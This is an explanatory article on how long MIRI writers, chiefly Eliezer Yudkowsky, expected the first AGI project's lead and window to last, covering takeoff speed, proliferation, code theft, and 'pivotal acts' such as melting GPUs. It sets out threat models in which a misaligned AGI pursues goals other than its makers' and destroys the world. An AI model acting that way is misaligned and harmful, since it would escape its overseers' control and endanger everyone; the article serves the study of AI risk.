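# How long MIRI authors expected the first AGI project's lead to last

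## The first AGI project and the terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and learn across all or most domains at human level or above. Between 2017 and 2022, writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), especially its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, estimated how long the first project to build AGI would have before others could do the same. Their estimates ranged from about three months to two years. They thought a careful project would need more time, and concluded that the first project would have to use its AGI to stop anyone else from destroying the world with another one.

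MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and at first wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had come to think that giving such an AI human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem. It took its present name in 2013. In 2017 its leaders grew more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. By 2020 they doubted that research would solve the problem in time, and in 2021 and 2022 they published much of their thinking about strategy. MIRI now puts much of its effort into informing the public and policymakers, and it calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved the problem.

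Yudkowsky is a decision theorist (someone who studies how an agent should choose), and his early blog posts led to LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place. Nate Soares worked as a software engineer at Google before he joined MIRI, according to MIRI's *Our Team*. He was its executive director in 2017 and is now its president. He and Yudkowsky published a book in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title literally. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

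The argument about the first project appears in several different kinds of text. MIRI (2017) included a version in a fundraising appeal, as background for donors. Yudkowsky gave a compact version in September 2021, in a long online conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful than Yudkowsky. Soares moderated the conversation. Yudkowsky gave a third version in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Several of the definitions come from Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the pages on AI.

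Some readers mistook the 2017 version for MIRI's own plan. Rob Bensinger of MIRI clarified in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things went well, and that MIRI was not trying to build AGI itself.

### AGI, alignment and takeoff

Unlike ordinary AI, AGI can transfer what it learns to new kinds of task. A narrow system may predict the shapes of proteins very well but, according to IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, be unable to apply what it has learned elsewhere. A general system could translate a contract, then learn to plan chemistry experiments, then work out why a company is losing money, without its makers retraining it for each job. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a system qualifies as AGI. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter statement of the case in Yudkowsky's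 list, defines general intelligence as whatever allows human brains to do astrophysics, even though evolution never selected anyone for that skill.

In his 2021 statement, Yudkowsky distinguishes two thresholds. The first is when AGI becomes possible at all, and the second is when it becomes possible to scale AGI far above human ability, for instance by giving it more computing power. He starts counting time after the second. An AGI about as able as a competent office worker would pass the first and might not endanger anyone.

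Alignment is the work of making an AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. If they ask for a cure for cancer, an aligned AGI looks for one that leaves the patients alive and does no great damage elsewhere, because that is what they meant. A misaligned AGI might understand the request perfectly well and pursue something else. MIRI's writers fear the second case because a very capable system with the wrong goal would be hard to stop, even if nobody had designed it to do harm. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asks only for good reason to believe that an AGI powerful enough to be of decisive use "will not kill literally everyone", and he thinks even this is extremely difficult.

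Takeoff is AI's climb from roughly human ability to far above it, and people argue mostly about its speed. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a fast climb is AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that taught itself the board game Go. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's list said that AlphaZero took three days to go from knowing only the rules to surpassing all human players and earlier programs. A takeoff is local when a similar climb happens across most fields of thought inside one project, while the rest of the world stays behind.

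The speed of takeoff affects how much a head start matters. If takeoff is slow, a project six months ahead has a somewhat better system than its rivals, but if takeoff lasts only weeks, the same lead may give the project a system too powerful for any rival to resist.

### Lead, window and proliferation

The lead is the time between the leading project reaching a capability and the next project reaching it. If one company's AI can first do a week of programming without help in January, and a rival's can do so in May, the lead is four months.

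The window is the period in which so few actors have AGI that they could all refrain from using it dangerously. Three laboratories, for instance, could agree not to scale up their systems and then monitor one another. Yudkowsky's 2021 statement concerns such a period, in which it is "socially possible" for a handful of actors to hold back. The window can outlast the first project's lead, since it stays open after a second project reaches AGI and perhaps after a third.

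Proliferation is the spread of AGI, or of the means to build it, to many actors. It might happen in a day if someone stole the files that make up an AGI and put them online, where anybody with enough computers could run them. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes a more gradual process, in which weaker and weaker actors, with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power, become able to build AGI.

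An invented timeline shows how far apart these quantities can lie. The projects and dates are fictitious.

| Date | Event | Projects with AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March 2031 | Alder, a company, builds the first AGI | 1 |
| 1 September 2031 | Birch, a rival company, builds one | 2 |
| 1 April 2032 | Cedar, a government laboratory, builds one | 3 |
| 1 January 2033 | A researcher publishes a much cheaper method | 3 |
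| 1 March 2033 | Twenty more groups build AGI with the cheaper method | 23 |

Alder's lead lasts six months, from March to September 2031. Many actors have AGI after two years, and the window closes only then, because three projects might reach an agreement but twenty-three almost certainly could not. An observer could therefore correctly say that the first project had six months or two years, depending on whether they meant its lead or the window.

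Now suppose that Alder needs ten months of safety work before it can put its AGI to any serious use. It finishes on 1 January 2032, four months after Birch has caught up. The lead was too short for this work, but the window was long enough if Birch held back for those four months. If Birch had scaled up its system in September, the remaining eighteen months of the window would have been no use to Alder.

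The ten months are yet another kind of quantity, a measure of what a project needs and not a prediction about its rivals. MIRI was describing a need in 2017 when it wrote that an adequate project must have a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety measures. That can be true even if no project ever has such a lead.

### The acute risk period and how it might end

The acute risk period is the time during which someone who builds AGI could soon destroy the world with it. On the hypothetical timeline, it has begun by 1 March 2031 at the latest. Proliferation does not end it, and it is still going on in March 2033, when there are twenty-three possible sources of danger.

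In its 2017 appeal, MIRI arrived at this term by reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. To choose such a future well, humanity would need a stable period in which to learn and deliberate without hurry. That period could not begin while AGI threatened to cause a catastrophe within a few decades, because people deciding under that pressure would probably decide badly. So the acute risk period had to end first. MIRI expected that ending it would take some new technology, and that the most likely way to get the technology soon enough was to have an AGI help develop it.

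For this job, MIRI had in mind a task-directed AGI, one built to carry out limited tasks under supervision without pursuing open-ended goals. If asked to paint one car pink, it would do so and stop, rather than paint every car it could reach or build more cars to paint. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts it with a "Sovereign", an AGI that acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the task-directed kind a genie. It can ask its users what they meant, both before it starts and while it works, and its makers can in principle limit its powers to what the task requires. The drawback is that its users keep control of a powerful tool and may be tempted to give it a bad order at any time.

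For the first project, a pivotal act is something done with its AGI that stops others from destroying the world with theirs. In 2021, Yudkowsky gave the example of having an AGI build microscopic self-copying machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip AI runs on. He meant it to show how powerful an act would have to be, and said he did not plan to do it. Curing cancer would do great good but would not qualify, because the next project could still build a misaligned AGI the day after.

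Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly, as any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. This includes acts that greatly improve humanity's chances without directly stopping any rival. Researchers also applied the word "pivotal" to catastrophes until around the end of 2021, when they narrowed it to good events, so in earlier texts an AI that wipes out humanity can count as a pivotal event.

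### The argument in five claims

With these terms, the argument can be put in five steps, though the numbering is not Yudkowsky's. He asked people who summarize his 2021 conversation with Ngo not to present any one point in it as his main argument, because he chooses his points according to what the other person doubts. The first four steps are claims about what will happen or how long things take. The fifth, which depends on them, is a claim about what the first project has to do.

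1. **Claim: one project gets AGI first.** Many groups are working on AGI, and at some moment the leading one can build it while the rest cannot. In Yudkowsky's 2021 wording this may also be a very small number of actors.

2. **Claim: others follow soon.** The leader's position wears away because the necessary chips are all over the world and researchers keep improving and publishing the methods. As *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* has it, weaker organizations become able to create AGI after the leading one, and an organization that drops out of the race merely slows the others' progress.

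3. **Claim: at least one of them will use it recklessly.** Recklessness here requires no wish to do harm. A group that scales up an AGI in the sincere and mistaken belief that it is safe has been reckless in the sense that counts. Yudkowsky's concern in 2021 was with the moment when too many actors hold code that will destroy the world if any of them turns up its intelligence.

4. **Claim: aligning an AGI takes longer than the others need.** The comparison in Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* is between a responsible project and one that cuts every corner, where both have the same ideas and similar computers. The responsible one takes considerably longer. For the argument to go through, the extra time has to exceed the lead, or the whole window if the other early projects hold back.

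5. **Claim: the first project must therefore use a limited AGI to stop the rest.** It cannot wait until it has an AGI that it could trust with everything, so it builds one with the least ability that will do the job and performs a pivotal act while few others have AGI. Yudkowsky's premise here is that people without AGI have no act of their own that would be enough; if they had, he told Ngo, they could go and do it now.

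## The figures from 2017 to 2022 and what each one measures

How soon other projects will follow the first one matters because alignment may take longer than they need. Yudkowsky and Soares put numbers on both lengths of time, mostly in passing, and often gave one or two years. In 2017 these figures usually meant the lead a project ought to have, while in 2021 they usually meant how long Yudkowsky thought its rivals would take to catch up. The difference is easy to miss because MIRI did not publish two of the 2017 texts until 2022, after the 2021 conversations had come out.

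### The lead a project ought to have

Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in November 2017, answers a researcher who had asked him what a good AGI project would look like. Yudkowsky writes that the project needs enough computing power, researchers and unpublished insights, in some combination, to give it "a 1+ year lead over less cautious competing projects". It also needs trustworthy people in charge, the ability to keep its ideas and code private (which he calls research closure), security against spies, a commitment to the common good, and someone who understands how hard alignment is.

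He describes several grades of performance for each of these dimensions. A project with "improving" resources has about the size and talent of Facebook's AI laboratory. It can finish an unusual piece of work a year or more before the general field, so long as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, doesn't decide to do it first. Yudkowsky guessed that the US National Security Agency would reach this grade if it started at once and grew no further. A project with "adequate" resources has a two-year lead on anyone else, and it isn't obvious that its competitors could catch up even if they tried. He called the grade above that unrealistic. It is a single worldwide project with vastly more computing power than anyone else, which could spend ten or more extra years on alignment. He advised against trying to create one, since the attempt would only produce a more dangerous competitor.

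Yudkowsky asks for a one-year lead in his summary, yet he puts a project with that lead in the "improving" grade, which he considers inadequate. Part of the explanation is that he measures the leads against different rivals. The "improving" project is a year ahead of the general field, but DeepMind may be ahead of it, in which case it is not the leading project. The "adequate" project is two years ahead of everybody. Yudkowsky also says that he normally sorts things into adequate and not adequate, and that he added the finer grades because the researcher wanted them. The most natural reading is that he considered one year the minimum and two years enough, provided that the project was also adequate in the other respects.

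Yudkowsky made one prediction in the 2017 document, and it was about the project's own work. In the scenario he thought most probable, the project would have to spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet align well enough for even a minimal pivotal act. During that time, anyone who removed the safety measures and ran the system at full power could destroy the world immediately. He gives this as his reason for demanding strict secrecy, which he thought had to cover ideas as well as code. A group that got the project's key ideas could build an unalignable AGI sooner and with a tenth of the labour. A lead of just over a year would barely cover even a one-year period of this danger, though Yudkowsky doesn't make that connection.

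He gave no figure for any real project's lead, but he called DeepMind the obvious candidate for a two-year advantage because of its many strong researchers and unshared tools. He thought it would have to publish less to keep that advantage and build on it. In its fundraising appeal the same year, MIRI gave no figure for the lead it asked for, but it expected that developers who had chosen their approach to AGI without alignment in mind would usually need to delay several years to align the result.

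MIRI's staff tried more than once to revise *Six Dimensions* but never got a version they were happy with. In 2022 they published the old draft with light edits and scattered reminders that it dated from 2017.

### Two figures from a 2018 interview

In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), a podcast transcript, Yudkowsky mentions "a year or less" and "two years or longer". The first is how long an AGI might take to grow enormously in power once it exists. He gives this "a bunch of probability, maybe not certainty", and says that the scenario he fears would not happen if the growth took twenty years. The second is the additional time researchers might need to work out how to build a mind that does one particular thing without destroying the world as a side effect. Neither figure is an estimate of how long the first project's lead would last.

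He did, however, tell Harris that even if the problem took only two years to solve, the delay was potentially enough to destroy everything. This implies that somebody less careful could build a dangerous AGI within those two years. That is an inference, and he said only "potentially", but it already points to the estimate he gave openly in 2021.

He also described a case in which the lead is useless because a responsible China builds AGI, then Russia copies the code and removes the safeties. The only long gap in the interview is ten years, his estimate of how much later people would stumble into AGI by accident than build it on purpose. That figure doesn't apply to a race between groups that are all trying to build AGI.

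### The group chat of September 2021

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions in an online chat with mostly anonymous participants, and MIRI published an edited transcript that November. When asked whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties, he said technical ones. He said that even if a handful of projects cooperated, or a handful of major governments that were unwilling to start nuclear wars over the matter, they could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". He repeated both figures a few messages later, and then mentioned only the two years before the world ends.

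By "or", he probably meant that it makes little difference whether the others take three months or two years, since the cooperating projects would fail either way. He didn't say which was more likely. This interval is closer to a window than to a lead, because several projects may already have AGI when it begins, and it ends when somebody outside the group builds one.

Another participant then tried to condense the argument, and asked Yudkowsky to correct the summary if it was wrong. The nearest competitor is at most N years behind, and N is less than two. Building an aligned AGI takes longer than N years, even for a group that already knows how to build an unaligned one. So at some point a competitor who doesn't care about safety builds the unaligned one. If A stands for the extra years that alignment takes, the summary comes down to this:

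A > N, with N < 2

The participant questioned the last step. They thought that surely nobody wants an unaligned AGI, so perhaps people could be talked out of building one, unless it took more than N years to make them all realize this.

Yudkowsky replied to the doubt but neither confirmed nor corrected the inequality. He wrote that many of the groups then working on AI would be eager to build such a thing because they would find it exciting or expect to make money from it, and didn't believe it would destroy the world. He then described how he expected AGI to spread in anything like the world of 2021. DeepMind would get it first. China, France or somebody else might steal the code immediately and run it with its limits raised. If nobody did, another group would have AGI "in another year". If that group was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded earlier that year, he could perhaps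 see it holding back too. But "in 2 years" AGI would start to reach Facebook AI Research, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another, and he did not see how the world could survive after that.

In this answer he gave separate values to two quantities that the participant had treated as one. The nearest competitor is about a year behind, so N is about one. But if that competitor holds back, the leader has about two years before the first reckless actor arrives. A leader that needed eighteen extra months would be in the position of the fictitious Alder, too late to stay ahead of its nearest rival but still in time if that rival held back.

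His two years could begin with DeepMind's success or with the second group's. If they begin with the second group's, the spread would start about three years after the first AGI. He more likely meant DeepMind's, since earlier in the chat he had given the cooperating projects two years before the world ends.

The three-month figure also appears later in the chat, for the case where a leading project publishes as usual and becomes secretive only in the last months, when it is obvious that its system will scale to AGI. Almost everything a rival needs is then public, so another group needs only three more months of work, and more groups follow. Yudkowsky thought that even if the first three groups kept their systems at a safe level, the fourth would not. He also imagined a builder who prevents the technology from spreading and "has 2 years in which to work", and he believed that even this builder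 would need a miracle. Perhaps a careless project gets three months and a very secretive one gets two years. That reading fits the chat, though Yudkowsky never puts it in those words.

Some of the same numbers appear in the chat with other meanings. When someone proposed frightening the public so that all AI projects would find their work harder, Yudkowsky asked whether this would cause three months of delay or two years. He also said that he didn't know how to slow the next competitor down by more than a couple of years, even in plausible best cases. Both are delays that somebody might impose on rivals, on top of the time the rivals would take anyway. At the head of the transcript, MIRI quoted Soares putting the odds of AGI by 2070 at around 85 per cent. That is a forecast of when the first project will succeed, and it is compatible with a lead of any length.

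### The conversation with Richard Ngo

On 5 September 2021, nine minutes into his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave the most careful version of his estimate. He said that once somebody can scale an AGI to dangerously superhuman levels, there will be a "3-month to 2-year period" in which only a very few actors have it. The two numbers are the ends of a range, and they clearly measure how long this period lasts.

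Yudkowsky's range of three months to two years applies "in the best-case scenario", where people have already overcome a lot of other social difficulties. In a worse scenario the window might be shorter than three months, and there might be none at all if a spy agency copied the code on the first day and ran it without limits. He doesn't rule out a window longer than two years, but nothing in his message gives reason to expect one.

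He also counted from a later moment than in the group chat, where he had counted from when DeepMind first had AGI. The two moments could be some time apart. He had said in the chat that it now seemed more plausible to him that the world might spend a while with AGI that was interesting but not superintelligent. If that stage lasted a year, a two-year window starting after it would end three years after the first AGI.

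Ngo did not respond to the figure, which is no evidence that he agreed with it. In his next message he suggested discussing a different kind of pivotal act, using AI to make faster progress on alignment than humans can. Yudkowsky suggested that summaries say he "sketched a hypothetical" in September 2021, and the range of three months to two years is best read as part of that hypothetical.

### The figures of 2022

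In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky writes that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do it as well. The claim appears in his item on why humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI. This time he gives no best case or range.

If five rivals arrive within two years, the nearest one must arrive sooner, so the leader's lead would be shorter than two years. If the five were evenly spaced over the 24 months, the lead would be 24 ÷ 5 = 4.8 months. Yudkowsky doesn't say how he expects them to be spaced. His figure from the chat, a second group after a year, also fits if four more groups follow during the next twelve months.

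Elsewhere in the same list he gives other intervals. If the leading project builds only a weak and harmless AI, he says, Facebook AI Research will destroy the world "six months later". If somebody stops Facebook, an open-source group might do it after a year. He says a pivotal act has to be powerful enough to prevent somebody else from destroying the world in "six months or three years", and at another point the next project needs two years. The shortest of these intervals, six months, is twice the shortest from 2021, and the longest, three years, is a year more than the longest from 2021.

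The numbers for Facebook are the hardest to reconcile. In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that AGI would start to reach Facebook after about two years, but in June 2022 he put Facebook six months behind the leader. He doesn't explain the change. He may have become more pessimistic about Facebook, but he more likely picked a familiar name and a round number to show that a safe but useless AI would not help for long. He chose these figures too loosely for them to show a trend. Together, they imply that rivals arrive within a few months to a few years.

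Later that summer Soares published *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, which he had written in July 2017. He imagines a company called DeepAI that has built a system with general abilities. If DeepAI didn't care about the consequences, it could have the system improving itself over and over within a year. Soares assumes this to ask what might force a more careful team to stop and redesign the system. The year is the time he assumes a reckless team would need to turn a general system into a dangerous one, not a lead or a forecast.

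According to the context added for publication, humanity needs a group that takes safety very seriously, can keep its secrets, and has enough of an advantage in resources to hope to reach AGI "with more than a year of lead time". The group's unpublished ideas count towards the lead. The passage describes what "Nate and Eliezer" expect, so somebody else may have written it, perhaps Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares with the editing. The year's lead is a requirement, and it matches the one Yudkowsky set in his 2017 summary.

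### A few weeks, in 2023

Yudkowsky mentioned a much shorter interval in a 2023 interview on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless (*Full Transcript*). He said that saving the world would take something like turning all the GPUs into Rubik's cubes, so that the world doesn't end when somebody else builds another AI "a few weeks later".

It seems safer to treat the weeks as a figure of speech than as a cut in his earlier estimate of months. He mentioned them while telling a story about the founding of OpenAI, and nobody had asked him how far apart the projects were. His point was that any AI able to save the world could also destroy it if somebody took it and removed its limits. When the hosts asked how long humanity had left, he said it could be three years or fifteen, but he was estimating when dangerous AI would arrive, not the gap between projects.

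### The figures side by side

The table lists the figures in the order their authors wrote or said them. In the last column, "forecast" covers anything the speaker expected to happen, however loosely he put it.

| Text | Written or spoken | Published | Figure | Quantity | Conditions | Kind of statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, original list | July 2017 | 2022 | Within a year | Time a reckless team needs to make a general system self-improving | Imaginary company | Assumption |
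| Yudkowsky, *Six Dimensions* | November 2017 | 2022 | More than 1 year; 2 years is adequate | Lead | Project is also adequate in other respects | Requirement |
| Yudkowsky, *Six Dimensions* | November 2017 | 2022 | At least 1 year | Time with an AGI that is dangerous and not yet usable | His most probable scenario | Forecast of the project's own work |
| MIRI's fundraising appeal | 2017 | 2017 | No number | Lead | Project takes alignment seriously | Requirement |
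| MIRI, Harris interview | 2018 | 2018 | A year or less | Time an AGI takes to become very powerful | None | Forecast |
| MIRI, Harris interview | 2018 | 2018 | 2 years or longer | Extra time for alignment | None | Forecast |
| Yudkowsky, group chat | September 2021 | November 2021 | 3 months or 2 years | Time until an outsider builds AGI | A handful of projects or governments cooperate | Forecast |
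| Yudkowsky, group chat | September 2021 | November 2021 | 1 year | Lead | Nobody steals the code at once | Forecast |
| Yudkowsky, group chat | September 2021 | November 2021 | 2 years | Time until AGI starts to reach many actors | The second group holds back | Forecast |
| Yudkowsky, group chat | September 2021 | November 2021 | 3 months | Lead | Leader publishes until the last months | Forecast |
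| Ngo and Yudkowsky | 5 September 2021 | November 2021 | 3 months to 2 years | Window | Best case | Forecast |
| *AGI Ruin* | 2022 | June 2022 | 2 years | Time until five more actors can destroy the world | None | Forecast |
| *AGI Ruin* | 2022 | June 2022 | From 6 months to 3 years | Time until another project destroys the world | Nobody performs a pivotal act | Forecast, by way of example |
| *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, added context | 2022 | 2022 | More than 1 year | Lead | Project is also careful and secretive | Requirement |
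| Bankless | 2023 | 2023 | A few weeks | Time until somebody else builds an AI | None | Passing remark |

Only two rows strictly forecast a lead, and both come from the group chat. One gives a year, which would barely meet the minimum Yudkowsky set in 2017 and is half of the two years he called adequate. The other gives three months, an eighth of what he called adequate. He didn't make this comparison himself, and the forecasts came nearly four years after the requirements.

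None of the forecasts includes a probability or a most likely value, so we can't tell from them how likely Yudkowsky thought a lead of, say, eighteen months was. He was also inconsistent about how many actors are too many. In the group chat, the fourth actor to get AGI destroys the world, while in *AGI Ruin* he counts six that could. If new actors got AGI every three months after the first, as in his example of a project that becomes secretive too late, the fourth would get it after nine months and the sixth after fifteen.

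## Where the figures came from

Yudkowsky was already arguing about head starts in January 1999, long before he put numbers on them. He was discussing nanotechnology, which in its most ambitious form means building things atom by atom, by email with the futurist Anders Sandberg. Sandberg expected a second group to repeat the first group's breakthrough fairly soon, because it would know the breakthrough was possible and could pick up hints by watching. Yudkowsky (1999) replied that people at the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, would naively publish their work, and that somebody else would then try to keep the technology to themselves. So he already worried that openness would help a less scrupulous group. But his view of how much a lead is worth changed considerably between 2008 and 2021.

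### The unbeatable lead of 2008

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog, and they and their colleagues later collected the exchange in a book. Yudkowsky expected a single AI's ability to jump suddenly, which he called "FOOM". By his own summary, reproduced in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the jump would take weeks or hours and put the AI so far ahead of everything else that it could soon produce technology that would take humans decades. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people build on one another's inventions over decades or centuries.

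They disagreed partly about whether one group could keep its gains to itself. A company that uses its own software to write better software still buys its chips from a firm like Intel and its power from an electricity company. It can't make either supplier improve faster, so its growth depends on everybody else's. Yudkowsky thought that a group with advanced nanotechnology might escape this limit, because it could make its own computers and solar cells from whatever material was available, and each improvement would help with the next.

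He expected AI to be a stronger case than nanotechnology. AI projects would have less in common, so they would find it harder to trade improvements. There would also be a stock of computers that nobody yet knew how to use well, and a project that learned how could grow very quickly. He thought the gaps between projects would probably be larger too, because progress in AI depended more on insight. He made these points in a quick reply to Hanson and did not say how large the gaps would be.

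A lead didn't need to be long in this picture. In the scenarios he discussed with Hanson, teams were racing to run software copies of human minds on very fast computers, and the leading team was ahead by one day in one scenario and by fifty minutes in another. So short a lead can be decisive if the leader grows enormously before anyone else starts. Suppose that a project's capability doubles every D weeks, and that a rival follows the same path L weeks later. While both are growing, the leader's advantage is

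2^(L ÷ D)

If the leading project is 26 weeks ahead and capability doubles every year, it is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every week, the same lead makes it 2^26, or about 67 million, times as capable. This calculation is a simplification and isn't Yudkowsky's, but it shows why he could treat the first project's lead as possibly final.

Yudkowsky's next long treatment of the subject was mostly about the speed of growth. MIRI announced the 93-page report in *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013). It was about the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter machine, which could build a smarter one again, until the result was far beyond human intelligence. People had often discussed this idea but rarely treated it formally. Yudkowsky tried to estimate how much more intelligence a given amount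 of additional work would produce, and he took much of his evidence from human evolution.

Natural selection is slow and can't plan ahead. A gene with an advantage of s needs about 2 ln(N) ÷ s generations to spread through a population of N. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 500,000, that is about 875 generations, and the gene has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading at all. Yet natural selection got from *Homo erectus* to modern humans in far less time than it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky concluded that engineers, who can plan, should not find the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* much harder than the earlier ones. If they needed eighty years to build an AI as able as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*.

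This argument bears on D, the time AI takes to improve, but not on L, the distance between projects, which depends on how many groups are working and what they know about one another's methods.

### The held-back AGI of 2017

In *Six Dimensions*, Yudkowsky expected the first task-directed AGI to stay far below the level of a real superintelligence. He no longer described a leader that lets its AGI grow as fast as it can. The AGI's designers would repeatedly have given up capability to keep the system understandable, which would greatly limit how far it could modify itself. They would have to supervise it constantly, and would barely be able to prevent it from creating an unaligned superintelligence, inside itself or in the outside world.

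Such an AGI could not defend itself, or anyone else, against an unrestricted superintelligence. It could not even monitor other AGI projects discreetly while leaving them mostly free. Yudkowsky thought the monitoring would have to be so strict that it would be simpler and safer to run any further AGI work on the original system.

If the leader holds its system at some level of capability, a rival L weeks behind reaches that level L weeks later and can then pass it. Fast growth then helps the rival. If its capability doubles every week and it doesn't stop, it is sixteen times as capable as the leader a month after catching up. The length of the lead hardly mattered when the leader could grow without limit, but now it is the time the leader has to finish its work.

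The same trade-off between alignment and capability is his reason for calling the challenge unwinnable unless some project has a reasonable lead.

Yudkowsky also expected close rivals because of recent history. As he understood it, Demis Hassabis had been trying to give DeepMind a large advantage in resources until Elon Musk "blew it up" and started an arms race and a fashion for openness. Musk was on OpenAI's board when Yudkowsky wrote this. Yudkowsky may have been unfair to Musk, since other companies had their own reasons to invest in AI, but he clearly thought the best chance of a long lead had existed a few years earlier.

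### What he changed in 2021, and what he kept

In the group chat, a participant asked Yudkowsky how likely a very fast takeoff was. He answered that reality had turned out even more extreme than the position he had defended against Hanson. Quite simple systems had started to generalize, and they had improved quickly with more computing power. He had previously thought that fast gains would require an AI to improve itself. Now he could imagine people scaling a system up to a human level and somewhat beyond without self-improvement, so the world might spend a while with AGI that wasn't superintelligent. He didn't know whether this would help.

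In a second conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether Yudkowsky's early writing had put too much weight on AI that improves itself. Yudkowsky said his mistake had been to concentrate on an interesting way for AI to become powerful, and on his best reply to Hanson, while a more boring way arrived first, in which people simply used thousands of specialized chips and got results. Ngo thought the lesson was that tidy theories apply less well in the messy real world. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying the theory had been right about its own subject, which was how an AGI could go much further once it was already capable.

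Yudkowsky therefore kept the dangerous part of the 2008 view, telling Ngo that a sufficiently smart AGI will still FOOM if people lose control of it. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky discussed takeoff with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to transform the economy more gradually. Yudkowsky had already commented on an essay by Christiano, saying that he mainly expected the economy to go on growing at about 5 per cent a year and then for everybody to die within seconds.

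Between 2008 and 2021, then, Yudkowsky came to expect that there might be a period before the jump, and that a responsible project would spend it trying to align a system it did not dare to scale up.

### Why the window depends on restraint

In the chat, Yudkowsky comes close to saying that the window matters because the leader holds back. He describes an AGI that its builders could make more powerful by adding computing resources, and an extended period in which they can't add very much without everyone dying. The rivals matter because they arrive during this period.

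In his comments on Christiano's essay, he gives a second reason for restraint. Suppose a project has an AI that can design tiny factories, but not ones good enough for a pivotal act. The operators wait, because showing it off would attract unwelcome attention and what it can do so far would not save the world. In another example, the operators notice that their AI has begun to avoid actions they would see as bad. In the better version of this story, they back off and try to align it but fail, and even if they then refuse to go on, "somebody else will proceed anyways".

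The window is hard to make sense of without this restraint. If the leader turned its AGI up fully on the first day, it would either destroy the world or, by enormous luck, have an aligned superintelligence that no rival could threaten. Either way, it wouldn't matter whether the second project came three months or two years later.

There is some evidence that the change was smaller than this makes it seem. In 2008, Yudkowsky told a reader that in real life he expected somebody to use very powerful nanocomputers to brute-force an unfriendly AI (one built without the theory needed to make it safe), and that the world would end soon after. He was already afraid that a careless group would get there first. He later added the possibility that a careful group would get there first and still not be safe.

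Yudkowsky's 2008 reason for expecting large gaps, that AI depended on insight, had also become weaker by 2021, although he doesn't mention this. By then he was surprised by how little complexity a system needed before it began to generalize. If the remaining insights are few and simple, a rival has less to discover and should catch up sooner. A lead could also last longer, because an AGI that needs huge amounts of computing power is out of reach for groups that can't pay for it. That would make it easier to keep a lead over hobbyists than over another large company, and Yudkowsky expected AGI to spread in roughly that order, to large companies first and hobbyists later.

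### How the others catch up

Much of what a rival needs may already be public. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky said that a research group with a result can keep quiet, announce and demonstrate it, publish a paper explaining the method, release the code, or release the finished model. Each further step earns the researchers more prestige but leaves less time before somebody builds AGI. He compared that time to a shared pasture that everyone has a reason to overgraze. His three-month figure for a leader that becomes secretive too late reflects this habit of disclosing results.

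Rivals can also make the discoveries themselves, and Yudkowsky's one-year figure for the next laboratory is based on this route. In 2017, though, he complained about researchers who argue against secrecy by saying that someone else will probably publish a similar idea six months later. If they were right, a secretive project could keep any single idea to itself for about six months, and a two-year lead would be very hard to build. Yudkowsky apparently believed that a strong group could keep some ideas to itself for much longer. His one-year forecast is consistent with this if he assumed that the leading laboratories would keep publishing as they did in 2021.

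Yudkowsky expected AGI to resemble MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games without being told their rules, at least in that its performance would keep rising as it got more computing power. He thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, did not scale in this way. With a system like MuZero, someone who stole the leader's code would not have to discover anything, and could overtake the leader almost at once by raising the system's limits and running the code on more machines.

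Yudkowsky thought it wouldn't help much if most thieves were sensible. He imagined the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all stealing a copy. China and Russia decide not to run it, but France passes it to three French companies, and everybody dies. In the 2017 document he also expected trouble when several governments have the code, because at least one will misjudge the danger and each will be afraid of the others. In 2021 he added that the original builders might be so worried about an arms race that they push ahead too fast.

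Ideas can leak even if the code doesn't. Yudkowsky expected that if 150 people at a company knew the key ideas, some of them would talk cheerfully about them over a beer with outsiders present. He expected people of doubtful loyalty, including anyone with a system administrator's access, to copy the ideas once things visibly began to go wrong. In 2017 he wanted security to cover any information that would let an outsider recreate the code within about a year.

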